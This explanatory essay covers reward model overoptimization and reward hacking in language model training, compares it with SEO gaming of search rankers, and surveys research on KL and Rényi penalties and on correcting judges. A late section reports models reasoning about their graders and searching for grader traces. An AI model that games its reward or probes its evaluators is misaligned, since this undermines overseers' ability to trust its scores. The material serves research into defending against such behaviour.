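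### Exploitation without intent

People in the SEO industry want to rank higher and form theories about how to do it, but a policy can exploit a reward model without any such aim or theory. The clearest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model chose the answers, and a much larger one supplied what they treated as the true score.

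| Responses sampled | Chosen answer | Small model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The language model was the same in every row. It wrote the tornado answer by chance, and the search through 100 responses found the reward model's mistake. True scores are noisy on a single question like this one, so the overall trend appears only in averages over many questions.

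A policy without intent also can't plan an exploit, as companies did when they rented sections of newspaper sites because they had worked out that a ranker would credit their pages with the newspaper's reputation. A policy can be rewarded only for what it happens to write. If it produces some trick once in a million responses, 100,000 samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. We should therefore expect a policy to find common, simple faults, such as a preference for long answers, sooner than companies gaming search would, and elaborate schemes later or never.

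### Limiting how far a policy moves

Google can demote a site, but it can't stop the owner from rewriting every page. A developer can make large changes costly while the policy is still training. The usual method is the KL penalty. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy does. Training then maximizes

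$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first term is the policy's average reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from the original model is penalised. If 1 percent of the original model's responses have some trait and training raises the share to 50 percent, with nothing else changed, the KL divergence is 1.6. If the share starts at 0.01 percent instead, the divergence is 3.9. The penalty therefore discourages originally rare behaviour, whether it is good or bad.

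Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as the divergence grows. They used models of the GPT-3 generation, with reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters as proxies and one of 6 billion as the true reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and true reward set to 0 at the start, their results fit two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

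The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at $d = a/2b$ for the first and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for the second. The table uses invented constants, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n and $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
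| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | – | **1.48** |
| 12 | 144 | – | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | – | 0 |

A zero means the responses are no better than they were before optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so in this example best-of-n sampling peaks at about 150 samples, and reaching a divergence of 16 would take 24 million. The blank cells are for divergences it cannot practically reach. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can reach much higher divergences, although it improves the responses less per unit of divergence.

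Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Making the policy five times larger hardly moved the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Quality also rose and then fell under the rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*.

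Search has no counterpart to these curves, since nobody can measure how far the web has moved from what people would have published without search engines. A developer can at least measure how far a model has moved and stop training, but the curves don't give a stopping point that works for every reward. Aouad and colleagues argue that the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model. Doubling the data would then justify only 0.69 more divergence, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify 6.2 more. They tested their theory by selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed model, so it still needs to be tested with trained policies.

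The penalty is also crude. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, since true reward at any given divergence was about the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests that the path training takes also affects true reward. The researchers measured divergence from a reference model that they replaced several times with the current policy. In theory, $k$ such stages should give the same result as one long run with the penalty divided by $k$. The proxy reward was about the same, but the true reward was significantly higher in the staged run.

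### When rare errors are very large

A KL penalty can fail altogether if a reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful than that model.

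To see why, suppose the probability of an error of at least $t$ points is $e^{-t}$ under a light tail and $1/t^2$ under a heavy tail. The policy raises the share of responses with such errors to $10/t$, which adds at least 10 points to its average reward in every row.

| Error size $t$ | Share of responses | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
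| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.001 | 4.6 |

Gaining 10 extra points always requires about 10 units of divergence under the light tail. Under the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero, because the policy needs only a few responses with very large errors, and those were not very rare to begin with.

The last column shows a possible remedy, the Rényi divergence. Its simplest version is

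$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Squaring $\pi(y)$ heavily penalizes making a rare response thousands of times more likely, so the penalty no longer vanishes. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried such penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, raising the rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to create heavy tails. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, that score followed the training reward more closely.

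Ordinary reward models may not have this fault. Kwa and colleagues tested two of them on thousands of texts and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1 percent of responses would have required 13 units of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Zhang and colleagues also say that widely used reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

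A reward with a ceiling, such as a rubric score from 0 to 1 or a sum of sigmoids, can't fail in this way. BM25's ceiling similarly limits the effect of a faulty feature. A plain weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features isn't guaranteed to have a ceiling, so its developer might want to add a curve that levels off. But a ceiling can be a mistake where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge losses if the reward clipped them.

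The rubric experiments showed that bounded, light-tailed rewards still go wrong. According to Kwa and colleagues' theory, a light-tailed error does no lasting harm if it is independent of quality. They suspect that Gao and colleagues' curves declined because the errors weren't independent of quality, so the responses a reward model overrated were also worse.

Reward errors near the top of the scale do the most damage. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal policy draws 63 percent of its responses from the top tenth and less than 1 percent from the bottom half, at a KL divergence of only 1.3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, therefore had GPT-4.1 refine rubrics by looking for differences between pairs of already excellent answers. On health questions, a policy trained with the refined rubrics beat a fixed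 opponent 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for one trained with the first drafts. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, but the policy's HealthBench score rose as well, from 0.300 to 0.351. The comparison with search holds here, since LambdaRank also concentrated on mistakes near the top of the results.

### Starting again from an earlier model

When Google launched Panda, the content farms still had their writers, their pages and what they had learned about ranking. But a developer who finds a fault in a reward can delete the policy, correct the reward and train a new policy from the original model, which hasn't learned to exploit the fault.

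Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much this helps. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy in four rounds. In each round, they used a larger reward model in place of people to collect fresh preferences on the current policy's responses. They then trained a new reward model on those preferences and used it to train the policy again. Starting every round from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried over what they had learned often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

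Continuing from the last policy most resembles a search engine's situation, in which the ranker changes and the publishers keep their experience. A developer who patches a reward in the middle of a run should therefore expect more of the trouble that Google had than one who starts afresh. Starting afresh still left some over-optimization after the fourth round, and most of the improvement came in the first three. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far also helped a great deal, so the developer should discard the policy but keep the preference data, which shows how the policy cheated.

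A developer can train a policy to see which reward errors it exploits. Suppose a judge overrates one kind of bad response, which the original model writes once in 1,000 responses. An expert who checks 100 of the original model's responses has a 90 percent chance of seeing none of that kind. If the judge's error is seven times the KL penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that kind of response by $e^7$, or about 1,100, and writes it 52 percent of the time.

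Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose to look for such errors where optimization would lead:

1. Train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample its responses, keeping a larger share of the less likely ones.
3. Have experts label these responses, and correct the judge.
4. Train the real policy from the original model.

In a simplified case, each label corrects the judge on one response only, and 1,000 different bad responses together make up 1 percent of the original model's output. The paper's formulas imply that about 20,000 labels chosen by the new method will almost certainly cover them all, while more than 180,000 labels on ordinary samples would probably still miss enough of them for strong optimization to find. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with ordinary samples left the reward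 hacking in place, while the new method reduced it. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually can't check.

A search engine has no equivalent of this trial run, because publishers adapt only after it releases a new formula.

All of this depends on someone noticing that a run has gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' check for stalled progress may make that easier. Even after a release, a developer can restore an old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

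### Policies that reason about their graders

It is no longer safe to assume, as we have so far, that the policy doesn't know it is being scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models in OpenAI's o3 line often reason about what an evaluation is testing. They consider looking for traces of the grader, and sometimes do look. Such reasoning was more common late in reinforcement learning than early. The overall rate was lower in GPT-5.5 than in the late o3-line model, so it doesn't rise with every new model. The researchers also couldn't establish that the reasoning caused the models' behavior.

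A policy that forms theories about its grader is more like an SEO firm. It could try a trick that it would almost never find by chance, so hiding the grader's details would be more useful. Strategic classification theory, which assumes that people choose how to respond to a rule, would also fit it better. Such a policy may find plain-language criteria especially easy to guess. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it.

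### How good is the evidence from search?

The history of search is also weaker evidence than its twenty-five years suggest, because it is closer to one long case than to a series of independent trials. It comes mostly from a handful of companies. Google handled nearly 90 percent of general searches in the United States in 2020, and site owners everywhere wrote for its ranker, so what happened at Bing or DuckDuckGo was partly a side effect of what Google rewarded.

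Few of the important numbers are public. Google has said how many searches some updates affected, but not how long the improvements lasted. The best outside study covered one year and one type of query. Much of the information from inside Google comes from legal proceedings in which the company had an interest in how its features were perceived.

Advertising is a rival explanation for any decline in quality. Brin and Page argued in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would tend to favour advertisers over users. In 2019 emails made public through the antitrust case, Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that the search team was getting too involved with advertising. The 2024 ruling cites a 2020 Google study that found the company wouldn't lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. Google says that advertising doesn't affect the ranking of unpaid results.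 Even so, a company that loses no search revenue when results get worse has less reason to improve them, and many content farms earned their money from ads that Google supplied.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the searches that attract spammers, such as those for product reviews, also attract advertisers. Comparing Google with Kagi, a small subscription search engine with no ads, wouldn't separate them either, since hardly anyone tries to rank highly on Kagi.

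Advertising doesn't explain the individual exploits, though. Stuffed keywords, link farms and J. C. Penney's paid links raised particular pages through particular features, often by a mechanism simple enough to calculate. The longer trend is harder to explain. Repairs may have failed to keep up because publishers always found another feature to exploit, or because Google had too little reason to try harder. By contrast, researchers can control and repeat training experiments, but most use small models and last a few hundred or a few thousand steps, which is too short to show how many rounds of repair a reward would need over years of use.
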